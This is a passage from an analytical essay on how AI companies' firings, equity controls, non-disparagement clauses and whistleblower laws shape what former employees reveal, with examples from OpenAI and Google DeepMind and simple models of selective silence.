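Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but had not said what he did wrong or put anything in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation. They wrote that Korbak had made every effort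 to follow the rules in place at the time.

Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable to humans. He said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. According to the letter, he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

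Wang said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she said she no longer needed it. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes. The three also denied being the source for The Information's article about Astra.

OpenAI denied that it had fired the three researchers for raising safety concerns. It told Huo that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a public statement, it described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid 'suspicious' exit claims* (2026). The company did not specify the breach. It said it agreed with the researchers'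 recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

The letter is consistent with OpenAI being right about some of this. Balesni did share documents with outsiders, Wang did open the email, and people who work under half-written rules can break them in good faith. An employer may also have decent reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal. But OpenAI asked the public to believe in serious misconduct that it would not describe, and the researchers probably couldn't publish the messages that might clear them without breaching confidentiality.

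The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) noted that all three had regularly posted about AI safety in the weeks before they were fired. This is weak evidence of retaliation, because many of their colleagues had also taken a public position that summer and, as far as anyone knows, kept their jobs. Korbak and Balesni differed more clearly from their colleagues in their close contact with outside safety groups, which they say was the reason OpenAI gave for firing them.

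The dismissals could silence other people even if OpenAI had good grounds. An employee who doesn't know which message got Korbak fired can only avoid sending a similar one by telling METR less. The three researchers aren't neutral judges of whether their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, but their letter also asks OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations, which is sensible whoever is right about the firings. METR declined to comment to Huo. Two possible explanations from Barnes's list are that METR depends on OpenAI's cooperation and that it has a reputation for neutrality to protect. Or METR may just have a policy of not discussing other organisations' staff.

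### Control over share sales

A private company can also use its control over tender offers to pressure former employees. Excluding someone from a sale, as OpenAI once threatened to do, is probably easier than cancelling their vested equity, because the company may not need to give a reason. Former employees also face the same worry before each new sale.

Barnes wanted to give most of her equity away, but OpenAI did not allow her to donate it, put it in a charitable fund or give it to another employee. She would have sold it earlier, but she could sell only occasionally. So she ran an organisation that evaluated AI companies while owning part of one, and could end the conflict of interest only when OpenAI arranged a sale.

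A stock-market listing eventually removes most of this control, because shareholders can sell to strangers through a broker. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 did not do so at once, because insiders still had billions of shares locked up after the first days of trading, as MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported. Before the listing, the company had considered letting existing shareholders sell some stock in the offering, along with longer lock-ups than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. The shares had opened at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 on 20 November, so the shares of employees who couldn't sell had lost about a fifth of their value at the opening price.

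A lock-up is less useful for punishing a critic than control over tender offers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported that Anthropic's prospectus listed the earliest dates on which additional restricted shares might become eligible for sale. Employees can plan around published dates, and lock-ups usually apply to whole groups of shareholders, so a company would find it hard to single out one former employee quietly.

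Suppose Ruth's company lists its shares, her lock-up ends, and her 2,000 shares are still worth $300 each. If she criticises the company and the price falls by 2%, she loses $12,000. While the company was private, it could have kept her from selling any of her $600,000 in shares for years. She now risks much less by speaking, at least if she sticks to opinions and public facts.

The computing-power figures are still confidential, and a stock market listing may make them riskier to reveal. If Ruth sells her shares and then publishes figures important enough to move the share price, she could face an insider-trading investigation.

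## Why terms that may be unenforceable still deter

Before Ruth publishes anything, she takes her exit papers to an employment lawyer, who tells her that a court might refuse to enforce parts of them. This advice may not change what she does.

A former employee's contract may forbid her to criticise the company for the rest of her life. A court might enforce only part of that ban, and perhaps let her describe conduct she reasonably believed was illegal. But whether she speaks depends on what she expects to happen to her. If she doesn't know the law, a void ban can deter her as much as a valid one, though neither can deter her if she has never read it.

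Some former OpenAI staff underestimated the risk these terms posed, and others overestimated it. Beth Barnes assumed that the company couldn't possibly sue her for saying something true and reasonable, although the release had no exception for true statements. Others believed OpenAI would cancel their units if they didn't sign, and learned only later that it had never done so.

### How a threat works without a lawsuit

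Suppose Ruth signed papers like OpenAI's. If she criticised the company and lost in arbitration, she would have to return her $600,000 in units and pay both sides' legal fees, which might come to another $600,000. Her lawyer estimates a 10% chance that the company would bring a claim, and a 30% chance that it would win if it did. Ruth would therefore have a 3% chance of losing $1.2 million, an expected loss of $36,000.

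Without the lawyer, she might have guessed that the company was 50% likely to bring a claim and 60% likely to win it. Her expected loss would then have been $360,000, ten times as much, even though the contract and the law were the same.

Even the lower figure may be enough to keep her quiet, because she earns nothing by speaking. If her warning is correct, most of the benefit goes to strangers. The calculation also leaves out the harm she could suffer even if she wins. She might have to pay lawyers for a year or more before recovering her fees, and a future employer could hold the dispute against her.

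Even Ruth's lawyer can give her only rough estimates in advance, because whether the law protects her can depend on what she reveals, whom she tells and what she reasonably believed at the time. Faced with that uncertainty, a cautious person would say much less than the law allows.

Secrecy keeps these fears from fading. If former employees could discuss their agreements with each other, they might discover that the company had never acted against anyone, but a ban on mentioning the agreement makes that harder. And if the company never sues, judges don't get the chance to declare its terms void.

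Suing a safety researcher would draw attention to her criticism and might force the company to hand over embarrassing documents. People who understand this should be less afraid. But the company can still get some of the benefit of a ban without paying for a lawsuit, and in many places the worst a judge can do to an overbroad clause is ignore it.

### Evidence from non-compete clauses

The best evidence that void terms affect behaviour comes from non-compete clauses, in which employees promise not to join a competitor for some time after they leave. California courts refuse to enforce almost all of these clauses, while courts in many other US states will enforce reasonable ones.

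*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used a 2014 survey of about 11,500 people in the US labour force to compare those who had signed a non-compete with those who hadn't, both in states that enforce the clauses and in states that don't. If only the law mattered, the clauses should have had no effect in states that don't enforce them.

In both groups of states, employees with non-competes were less likely to change jobs, and those who did move were more likely to avoid competitors. The researchers found no sign that people with non-competes searched less for work or received fewer offers. The difference arose when they decided whether to accept an offer. Even where the clause was void, employees often cited it as an important reason for turning down a competitor, and those who expected a lawsuit or court enforcement were more likely to cite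 it.

The employees in the survey weren't randomly assigned non-competes, so some of the difference in job changes could reflect the kinds of people and companies that sign them. The employees' own explanations make it less likely that this accounts for all of the difference, although people aren't always right about why they turned down a job.

A later paper by Prescott and Starr, *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (2024), found that employees tended to believe their non-competes were enforceable even when they weren't. Telling them the truth changed their beliefs and plans, but some still expected a void clause to affect whether they would take a new job. The experiment measured what people expected to do, which may differ from what they would do with a real offer.

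I expect a void ban on criticism to deter people at least as much as a void non-compete. Someone who ignores a non-compete usually gets a better job, and her new employer may pay for her lawyer, but a critic gets neither. Mistakes about non-competes are also easier to correct in California, because a lawyer can simply say that they are void. A lawyer would have to tell Ruth that her ban on criticism is void for some statements and possibly valid for others.

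But the people in the survey came from the whole workforce, and AI researchers are better able to pay for legal advice. Some researchers also believe that lives depend on what they know, which is a stronger motive to speak out than a pay rise is to change jobs. A critic can also partly comply by speaking vaguely or anonymously, while someone offered a job has to take it or turn it down. The study makes it plausible that void bans on criticism silence some people, but it can't show how many.

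### What the law protects

Several laws limit what a company can forbid its employees to reveal. They differ in whom an employee may tell and in whether she may report a danger when no law has been broken.

| Law | Telling an authority | Telling the press | Risks that break no law |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities Rule 21F-17 | Yes, the securities regulator | No | No |
| California's rule on separation agreements | Yes | Yes | No |
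| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Yes | Yes, on conditions | Yes, if they endanger health, safety or the environment |
| EU whistleblower directive, for the AI Act | Yes | Yes, on conditions | Only in part |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Yes | No | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |

### The securities rule and the July 2024 complaint

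Since 2011, Rule 21F-17 has forbidden anyone to impede a person from contacting the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about a possible breach of securities law. This includes "threatening to enforce" a confidentiality agreement, so a company can break the rule without suing anybody.

In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for requiring witnesses in internal investigations to sign a statement that threatened discipline if they discussed the matter without permission. The SEC knew of no employee whom the statement had stopped from coming forward, but it treated the risk of deterrence as sufficient grounds for the fine.

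Private companies are covered as well. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 over separation agreements that let departing staff report to the government but made them give up any whistleblower award. Congress created these awards to make reporting worth the risk, and they pay 10% to 30% of what the authorities collect in a successful case with penalties above $1 million. OpenAI's General Release contained a similar waiver.

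In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. They alleged that the agreements banned criticism without an exception for reports to the SEC, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made staff waive whistleblower awards. They asked the SEC to make OpenAI produce all its agreements, tell current and former staff about their rights, and pay a fine for each improper contract.

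OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. The published General Release supports the complaint about awards most strongly. It supports the one about consent less because it allowed reports to agencies, though the whistleblowers may have had other agreements in mind. The SEC doesn't normally confirm investigations, so outsiders can't easily tell what it did with the complaint.

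The rule would help Ruth only if her story involved securities law. If her managers raised money by telling investors that the safety team had far more computing power than it did, she could take the figures to the SEC. If they broke a promise to the team but didn't mislead investors, she probably couldn't rely on the rule. It wouldn't protect an interview with a newspaper in either case.

### California's two laws

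California law directly restricts bans on criticism. Since 2022, section 12964.5 of the state's Government Code has made it unlawful for a separation agreement to stop an employee disclosing "unlawful acts in the workplace", which includes any conduct she reasonably believes is unlawful. She may tell anyone, including a journalist. The company must also tell her that she has a right to consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would normally have included exactly five business days.

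This law does not cover dangers that are legal. If Ruth's company skipped tests that no law required, it could still hold her to the ban. Even if she suspected a crime, she might wonder whether releasing an unsafe model counts as an act "in the workplace", a phrase that fits harassment better than AI testing.

The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and fills part of this gap. It bars developers of the largest models from making or enforcing contracts that stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger involves no breach of the law. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, such as when a model helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control.

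SB 53 also requires big developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Bommasani and colleagues had observed that a company might breach its own safety policy without breaking any law. In California, breaching the published framework is now against the law, and covered employees can report it.

SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on making training faster may not qualify, even if she sees a test result that her managers buried. Because the text refers to employees, there is also some doubt about whether it covers people who have already left. The law protects a covered employee's disclosures to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, her managers or a covered colleague with the power to investigate, but not to a newspaper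 or an outside evaluator such as METR. It would therefore have given Tomek Korbak little protection for his conversations with METR.

### Britain and the European Union

British law protects disclosures to a wider range of recipients. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in an agreement between a worker and her employer to the extent that it would stop her making a "protected disclosure". To qualify, she must reasonably believe that she is acting in the public interest and that her information tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or harm. These include danger to someone's health or safety, even if no crime is involved.

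An employee can tell her employer or an official regulator fairly easily, but going to the press is harder. She must reasonably believe that what she reveals is substantially true, she can't be acting for personal gain, and going public must be reasonable in the circumstances. Normally, she must also have already raised the matter with her employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up if she did. A tribunal decides whether she met these conditions only after she has taken the risk.

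The law also protects information rather than opinion, and British courts have held that a disclosure needs enough specific facts to show the wrongdoing or danger. If Ruth worked in London and told a newspaper which tests her company had skipped, she might be protected, but she probably wouldn't be if she said only that she had lost trust in its leaders. But someone worried about a confidentiality duty would naturally choose the vaguer statement.

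Since August 2026, the AI Act has applied the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive covers former employees, and no contract can waive its protections. A whistleblower may report to the authorities straight away. She may go public if they fail to act in time, generally within three months, or if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation.

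The directive covers breaches of the law, including acts that defeat the law's purpose, so it doesn't protect every warning about a danger that is legal. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious risk may itself be a breach. It is less clear how much this helps an engineer in San Francisco whose contract falls under California law.

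### The federal bill

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to create one in May 2025, with five co-sponsors from both parties. The Senate sent it to the committee on health, education, labor and pensions (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Members of the House introduced a companion bill the same day, according to AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025*.

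According to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the bill would stop employers from retaliating against staff and contractors who report problems inside the company or to regulators, the Justice Department or Congress. It covers violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Under the last category, an employee could report a danger even if the company had broken no law, and she would not need to hold a safety job, which SB 53 requires. The bill would not protect someone who goes to the press.

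The bill had made little progress by the summer of 2026, when PolicySoup still listed the Senate version as in committee. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and a member of the new Congress will have to reintroduce it.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime ban

A dispute at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, became public in autumn 2026. It involved a ban on criticism that the company said it did not enforce against people who had left.

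Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently, resigned on 20 October over Google's military work. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that she had used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon in April. She also objected to Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with Israel.

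Liguori's employment contract restricted her public criticism of Google, but she gave the BBC an interview anyway. "In principle I'm not allowed to criticize Google for the duration of my life," she said, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). She added that "talking about facts is not criticizing". A court might disagree, since facts can damage a company's reputation, but her reading shows how someone can decide for herself that a ban is narrower than it looks.

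The Google whistleblower told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had always been ready to lose her job over her activism, but that "being sued by Google is different". Google's parent company was worth around $3.5 trillion. She told another interviewer, in Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026), that people's perception of the boundaries differs from "the real boundaries".

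British law might have protected some of what she said. She had first raised her concerns inside the company, asking to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, which a senior manager refused, and joining more than 600 colleagues in petitioning the chief executive against the Pentagon deal. Information about a danger to people's lives could qualify as a protected disclosure even if those people were abroad, but her remark that she felt ashamed to work at Google almost certainly couldn't. She might have had to defend an interview sentence by sentence.

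Her resignation led colleagues to check their own contracts, and some found similar lifetime bans. Those who hadn't known about the clause can't have kept quiet because of it. Publicity may even have frightened them at first, because they learned from it about a restriction they had forgotten or never noticed.

The Washington Post reported on the dispute on 3 November, after reviewing one employment contract and interviewing two current employees, who feared retaliation and asked not to be named (IBTimes, *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses*, 2026). Dozens of staff had joined an internal discussion of the ban, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984* (Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026).

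Many employees had signed the clause as a condition of getting the job. Someone leaving OpenAI could use what she already knew about the company to decide whether to refuse, but a new engineer at DeepMind had to accept a lifelong ban on criticising the company before she had seen anything to criticise, so she probably had little reason to object.

In response, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. Google also stopped applying the restriction to new hires after they leave, but it left existing contracts unchanged, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). A spokesperson said that the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to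 publicly discuss AI risks*.

An anonymous employee told the Post that if the clause can't be enforced, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Another possible explanation is that companies often copy standard terms from one contract to the next, and changing thousands of old contracts takes work. That explanation became weaker once staff had asked Google to remove the clause and Google had already rewritten it for new hires.

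The assurance offers some protection. English courts can hold a company to a promise not to use a contractual right if someone has relied on that promise, and Google would look foolish if it sued a critic now. But a company can often withdraw such a promise for the future by giving reasonable notice, and a former employee may want to speak in ten years, when other people run Google. The remaining risk also falls on the longest-serving staff, because only the newest have the better contract.

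The assurance doesn't cover criticism by people who still work there. In Slashdot's excerpt from the BBC report, Liguori says staff fear retaliation and damage to their careers, and feel watched. Google told the BBC it has channels for raising concerns safely and strict policies against retaliation. Liguori had found at least some internal channels unwelcoming. She told Breese that when she shared news articles about Nimbus with colleagues, messages containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a rule against aggressive language.

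It is therefore hard to say how much of the silence at DeepMind came from the clause. Employees told the BBC that their contracts made them afraid to speak, but a contract is also an easier reason to give than worry about promotion. Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned earlier that month, both criticised Google publicly before it gave its assurance, so the ban didn't stop everyone. Google could remove the clause as a reason for silence among former staff by sending each of them a signed amendment, and it would lose little by doing so if it never intends to sue.

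## How a penalty for speaking changes what the public hears

Google's staff blamed their contracts for their silence, while Beth Barnes put more weight on confidentiality and the companies' informal power. People usually object that all these pressures keep accurate criticism from the public. They argue that some people who leave AI companies have accurate criticism but expect a penalty for voicing it, such as losing equity or facing a lawsuit, and that some of them keep quiet because they care more about avoiding the penalty than about speaking.

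Employees can have valid criticisms of their company that the public hasn't heard. At OpenAI, staff who objected to the threat to their vested equity were right that the exit papers allowed the company to take it away. Jason Kwon said the provision dated from 2019, but the public learned of it only in May 2024. A penalty can deter employees from speaking if they expect it to be imposed, even where a court would throw the contract out.

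The third premise should also require that the people in question would otherwise have spoken. An evaluator who avoids criticizing AI companies in order to look neutral would keep quiet anyway, so cancelling her contract would not lead her to speak.

With that addition the argument works, but we can't infer from it how much accurate criticism the public loses. It also applies equally to mistaken criticism, since a penalty deters people who are wrong as well. A penalty reduces the number of claims the public hears and may also change the share that are true. That change is a selection effect, meaning a difference between the claims the public hears and all the claims insiders could make, caused by who chooses to speak.

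### Which critics drop out

Suppose 200 people leave an AI company. Sixty have an accurate criticism of it, 20 have a mistaken criticism that they sincerely believe, and the other 120 have no complaint. If there is no penalty for speaking, half of each group of critics speaks, so the public hears 30 accurate criticisms and 10 mistaken ones. The company then introduces a penalty, and the critics might respond in several ways.

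| | Accurate critics who speak | Mistaken critics who speak | Accurate share of what the public hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 30 (50%) | 10 (50%) | 75% |
| (a) Penalty deters both groups equally | 6 (10%) | 2 (10%) | 75% |
| (b) Penalty deters mistaken critics more | 9 (15%) | 1 (5%) | 90% |
| (c) Penalty deters accurate critics more | 3 (5%) | 4 (20%) | 43% |

In the three penalty cases, the public hears from eight, ten and seven critics instead of 40. An outsider who only counted critics could hardly tell these cases apart, even though nearly everything the critics say is right in one case and most of it is wrong in another.

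The 80 critics include three accurate ones for every mistaken one. The odds that a claim the public hears is accurate are therefore three times the rate at which accurate critics speak, divided by the rate at which mistaken critics speak. In case (c) this gives 3 × 5% ÷ 20% = 0.75, or three accurate claims for every four mistaken ones. Because the odds depend only on the ratio of the two rates, a penalty could silence nearly everyone and leave the accurate share unchanged. The share rises if accurate critics are more willing than mistaken ones to accept the penalty, and falls if they are less willing.

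One would expect case (a) if willingness to pay depended on things unrelated to accuracy. Ruth might risk her $600,000 because her husband earns a good salary, while an equally well-informed colleague with a large mortgage might not. Mistaken critics in this example are as sincere as accurate ones, so they feel the same duty to speak. OpenAI's ban had no exception for true statements, so on paper both groups faced the same loss.

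There are decent reasons to hope for case (b). Someone with an accurate complaint can expect colleagues, documents or later events to support her, which makes a lawsuit less frightening and speaking more useful. Someone who half suspects that her evidence is weak may stay silent once speaking could cost her money. British law has a similar effect, since it does not protect people who go to the press unless they reasonably believe that what they reveal is substantially true.

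Some experimental evidence points this way too. In *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018), people in a laboratory played employers who could break the rules, employees who could report them, and prosecutors who could investigate. Employers gained by dismissing their less productive employees. When making any report protected an employee from dismissal, employees became more willing to report real misbehaviour, but the less productive ones also filed unfounded claims to save their jobs. Prosecutors then responded less to reports, and misbehaviour did not fall as the researchers had predicted.

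Protecting everyone who made a report therefore made the average report less reliable. But the unfounded claims came from people who benefited from making them, and an engineer who has already resigned has no job to protect. The result applies better to current staff who fear dismissal. It also doesn't support a general penalty for speaking. In another version of the game, employees got protection only if an investigation confirmed their report. They filed far fewer unfounded claims than when any report earned protection, and they were still more willing to report real misbehaviour than employees with no protection. The reports improved because the rule treated true and false ones differently, which a ban on all criticism does not do.

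A penalty for speaking is most worrying when it suppresses accurate claims more than mistaken ones. OpenAI's threat to cancel equity put the most pressure on its longest-serving staff, who had the most equity and probably knew the most. A newcomer with little equity risked less by speaking, but was more likely to have misread what she saw. An accurate claim about safety tests also tends to rest on confidential figures, so making it breaches both confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements, while a sweeping and mistaken opinion may breach only the non-disparagement agreement.

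Confidence also affects who speaks. A researcher who is certain that her company will cause a catastrophe may be willing to give up $600,000 to warn the public. A colleague who thinks the company probably skipped two tests, and can see an innocent explanation for one of them, is less likely to give up the money. The public is therefore less likely to hear the colleague's claim, even though it is more cautious and may well be more accurate.

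No one has measured these rates at AI companies, and data from other industries are only a rough substitute. OpenAI's terms give little reason to expect case (b), because they threatened a penalty for true and false statements alike and took the most from the people with the longest experience. Case (a) seems a fair guess for general opinions about a company's leaders, since staff at all levels have some basis for them. Something closer to case (c) is plausible for detailed claims about internal decisions.

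### Facts that few people know

A penalty can silence many critics without hiding every fact they know, because the public may need only one person to reveal a fact. Suppose five former employees know about a buried test result, and each would independently reveal it with probability 0.5 if there were no penalty. The chance that at least one reveals it is 97%. If a penalty cuts each person's probability to 0.1, that chance falls to 41%.

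If 20 people had known about the result, there would still be an 88% chance of it coming out under the penalty. The penalty would reduce that chance from 50% to 10% if only one person had known. A penalty mainly hides facts that few people know, and decisions by a handful of senior managers are often known to few people.

Anonymous reporting is also more dangerous when only a few people could have made the report. Richter and Kusner (2026) point out in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* that a company can guess who complained without seeing the report, if an auditor arrives and only a few employees had access to the relevant information. Richter and Kusner consider the problem especially serious in AI, because employees and contractors are likely to notice many risks before anyone outside does.

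The economists Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude from a model in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* that an authority that reacts too readily to reports helps the wrongdoer direct threats at the informant, who then stops reporting. To prevent this, Richter and Kusner propose that the auditor choose whom to investigate partly at random, so that an audit doesn't prove that anybody complained. The auditor can limit how much a company learns from the audits. For example, if a company thought it equally likely that a particular report had or hadn't reached the auditor, the auditor could ensure that watching the audits raised the company's chance of guessing correctly from 50% to no more than 55%. The drawback is that the auditor sometimes investigates the wrong company. The scheme also protects only reports to an auditor, so it wouldn't protect an engineer who wants to warn the public.

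### What ten silent insiders show

When nobody complains, outsiders often take it as a good sign. The strength of that sign depends on how likely people would have been to complain if something were wrong.

Suppose outsiders put the chance of a serious safety failing at a company at 30%. Ten insiders would know of it, and none has said anything. If the failing exists and each insider would speak with probability 0.3, the chance that all ten stay quiet is 0.7 to the power of ten, or about 2.8%. If it doesn't exist, they have nothing to reveal, and silence is certain. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that the failing exists despite the silence:

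(0.3 × 0.028) ÷ (0.3 × 0.028 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.012

The silence of all ten insiders lowers the chance that the failing exists from 30% to about 1%. If a penalty cuts each insider's probability of speaking to 0.02, all ten would stay quiet 82% of the time even if the failing existed, and their silence would lower the chance only to about 26%.

| Insiders who would know of the failing | Chance of a failing after silence, if each would speak with probability 0.3 | The same, if each would speak with probability 0.02 |
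|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 29% |
| 10 | 1% | 26% |
| 50 | Almost zero | 14% |

A secret penalty misleads the public more than a known one because outsiders can't take it into account. Until May 2024, they had no reason to think that former OpenAI staff faced an unusual threat. If an outsider assumed that a former employee who knew of a serious problem had a 0.3 probability of speaking out, when the true figure was 0.02, the staff's silence would have made her almost sure that all was well, when it should hardly have changed her mind. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* criticized the ban on mentioning the agreement because it made it easy to mistake former employees' silence for a lack of serious criticism.

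Once OpenAI had released most people from the non-disparagement ban, their silence became better evidence that they had no damning opinions to share. It remained weak evidence about unpublished figures, because confidentiality duties still covered those.

A refusal to explain can also reveal more than silence. William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment safety team, announced in early 2024 that he had resigned and described some of his work there. Asked why he had quit, he answered "no comment", according to *OpenAI: Exodus*. Someone who is free to talk and content with their old employer can give a harmless reason, such as wanting a change, so his reply was some evidence that he was bound by a contract or had a grievance, though some people don't like discussing their careers in public.

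### When insiders keep quiet together

The calculation for ten insiders multiplies their probabilities of silence, which is valid only if they decide independently. Former colleagues rarely do. They may have signed the same agreements and heard the same warnings, and they may all hope to work for the same few companies.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company has frightened all ten insiders into silence, and a 50% chance that it has frightened none of them and each would speak about a real failing with probability 0.6. Each insider's overall probability of speaking is still 0.3. But the chance that all ten would stay quiet about a real failing is now about 50% instead of 2.8%, so their silence lowers the chance of a failing only to about 18%. One insider's silence alone would lower it to 23%, so the silence of the other nine adds very little evidence.

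Insiders may also all stay silent because each is waiting for someone else to speak first. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models several employees who decide at the same time whether to accuse an employer, who is more likely to retaliate if the accusations fail. When it takes more than one accusation to convict him, each employee is more willing to accuse if she expects the others to do so.

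Pei and Strulovici also show that adding witnesses can make their combined reports less informative. This happens when the punishment is severe and a judge convicts whenever it is likely enough that the employer committed at least one offence. The employer then does best to limit how many offences he commits. An employee who has seen one knows that her colleagues have probably seen nothing, so she expects to be the only one to report and hesitates.

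This result depends on each witness seeing a different possible offence. Ten engineers who know of the same buried test are better placed than the witnesses in the model because they can expect some support from each other. But they still have reason to fear being the only accuser, and if one public accusation makes the next one safer, critics will tend to come forward in groups. Five accusations in the same week may then be weaker evidence than five from people who each decided alone, at least if the later critics add no facts of their own.

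### Why silence can be bad news

Economists who study sellers take a much harsher view of silence. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a merchant selling closed boxes that could hold anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. The merchant knows the number and isn't allowed to lie, but he can say as little as he likes. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a merchant with even three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", there must be exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven. He can't gain by being vague, so he reveals the true number.

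Paul Milgrom published a similar argument the same year. As CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains, the company with the best news reveals it. Investors then know that any company still silent doesn't have the best news, so the company with the second-best news reveals its news too, and so on. Economists call this process unravelling.

On this view, outsiders should assume the worst about a company that could easily publish a safety test and doesn't. The argument is reversed for a critic like Ruth. If she wants people to grasp how bad things are, she has a reason to disclose failings. Insiders with the worst stories would speak first, then those with slightly milder ones, until silence meant that an insider had nothing to complain about.

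Grossman assumes that revealing the truth is free, that others can verify it, and that buyers know the seller has the information. None of this holds for Ruth. She faces a penalty for speaking, she can't publish the documents that would prove her claim, and outsiders don't know whether she ever saw the test results.

A penalty for speaking can by itself keep many failings from the public. Suppose failings range in severity from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and each insider wants the public's estimate of the severity to be as high as possible. Speaking reveals the true severity but carries a penalty that she values at 20 points. In the only stable outcome, insiders speak about failings above 40, and the public correctly infers that undisclosed failings have an average severity of 20. An insider who knows of a failing of 30 stays silent because speaking would raise the public's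 estimate by only 10 points, less than the penalty. The penalty silences insiders who know of failings up to twice its size, so a penalty of 50 would silence everybody.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts whose release wouldn't hurt their company's future earnings. A well-known answer that grew out of his work is that outsiders can't be sure the manager has a forecast at all, so a manager who stays silent about bad news can be mistaken for one with no news. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a common theme of later research is that unravelling fails if the amount of evidence is uncertain and people can't prove that they have none.

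An AI company can hide a bad test result by staying silent. If it publishes nothing about whether its model could help build a biological weapon, outsiders can't tell whether a test found a danger or the company never ran one, but its employees usually can. A contract that keeps them quiet therefore makes the company's silence look less suspicious.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats a cost of speaking and a lack of information as versions of one problem, in which each person has a private cost of speaking that outsiders can only guess. If everyone has the same cost, the result is the example with the 20-point penalty. If each person's cost is either zero or infinite, the result is Dye's case, because outsiders can't distinguish someone who can never speak from someone who knows nothing.

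This is close to the position of former OpenAI staff in early 2024. Only some had signed, and the secrecy clause kept outsiders from knowing who. Bertomeu and colleagues find that people disclose more when the costs of disclosure are lower, and that greater uncertainty about those costs reduces disclosure when the costs are low or outsiders know little to begin with. If that carries over to former employees, publishing a company's exit terms would lead to more disclosure even if the terms stayed the same.

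The model applies to Ruth only in part. It describes people who want to look as good as possible and whose disclosures others can verify. When tested on company earnings forecasts, it explained why managers sometimes volunteer bad news. Ruth may instead want the public to have an accurate picture, and she may be unable to prove anything.

What former employees know also becomes outdated. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models people who hold exact observations of something that keeps changing, and who can prove how recent their observations are only by paying. Only those with recent observations do so, and the rest stay silent. An engineer who left three years ago may likewise decide that what she knows about the safety team is no longer worth a dispute with the company.

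### The list of former OpenAI staff

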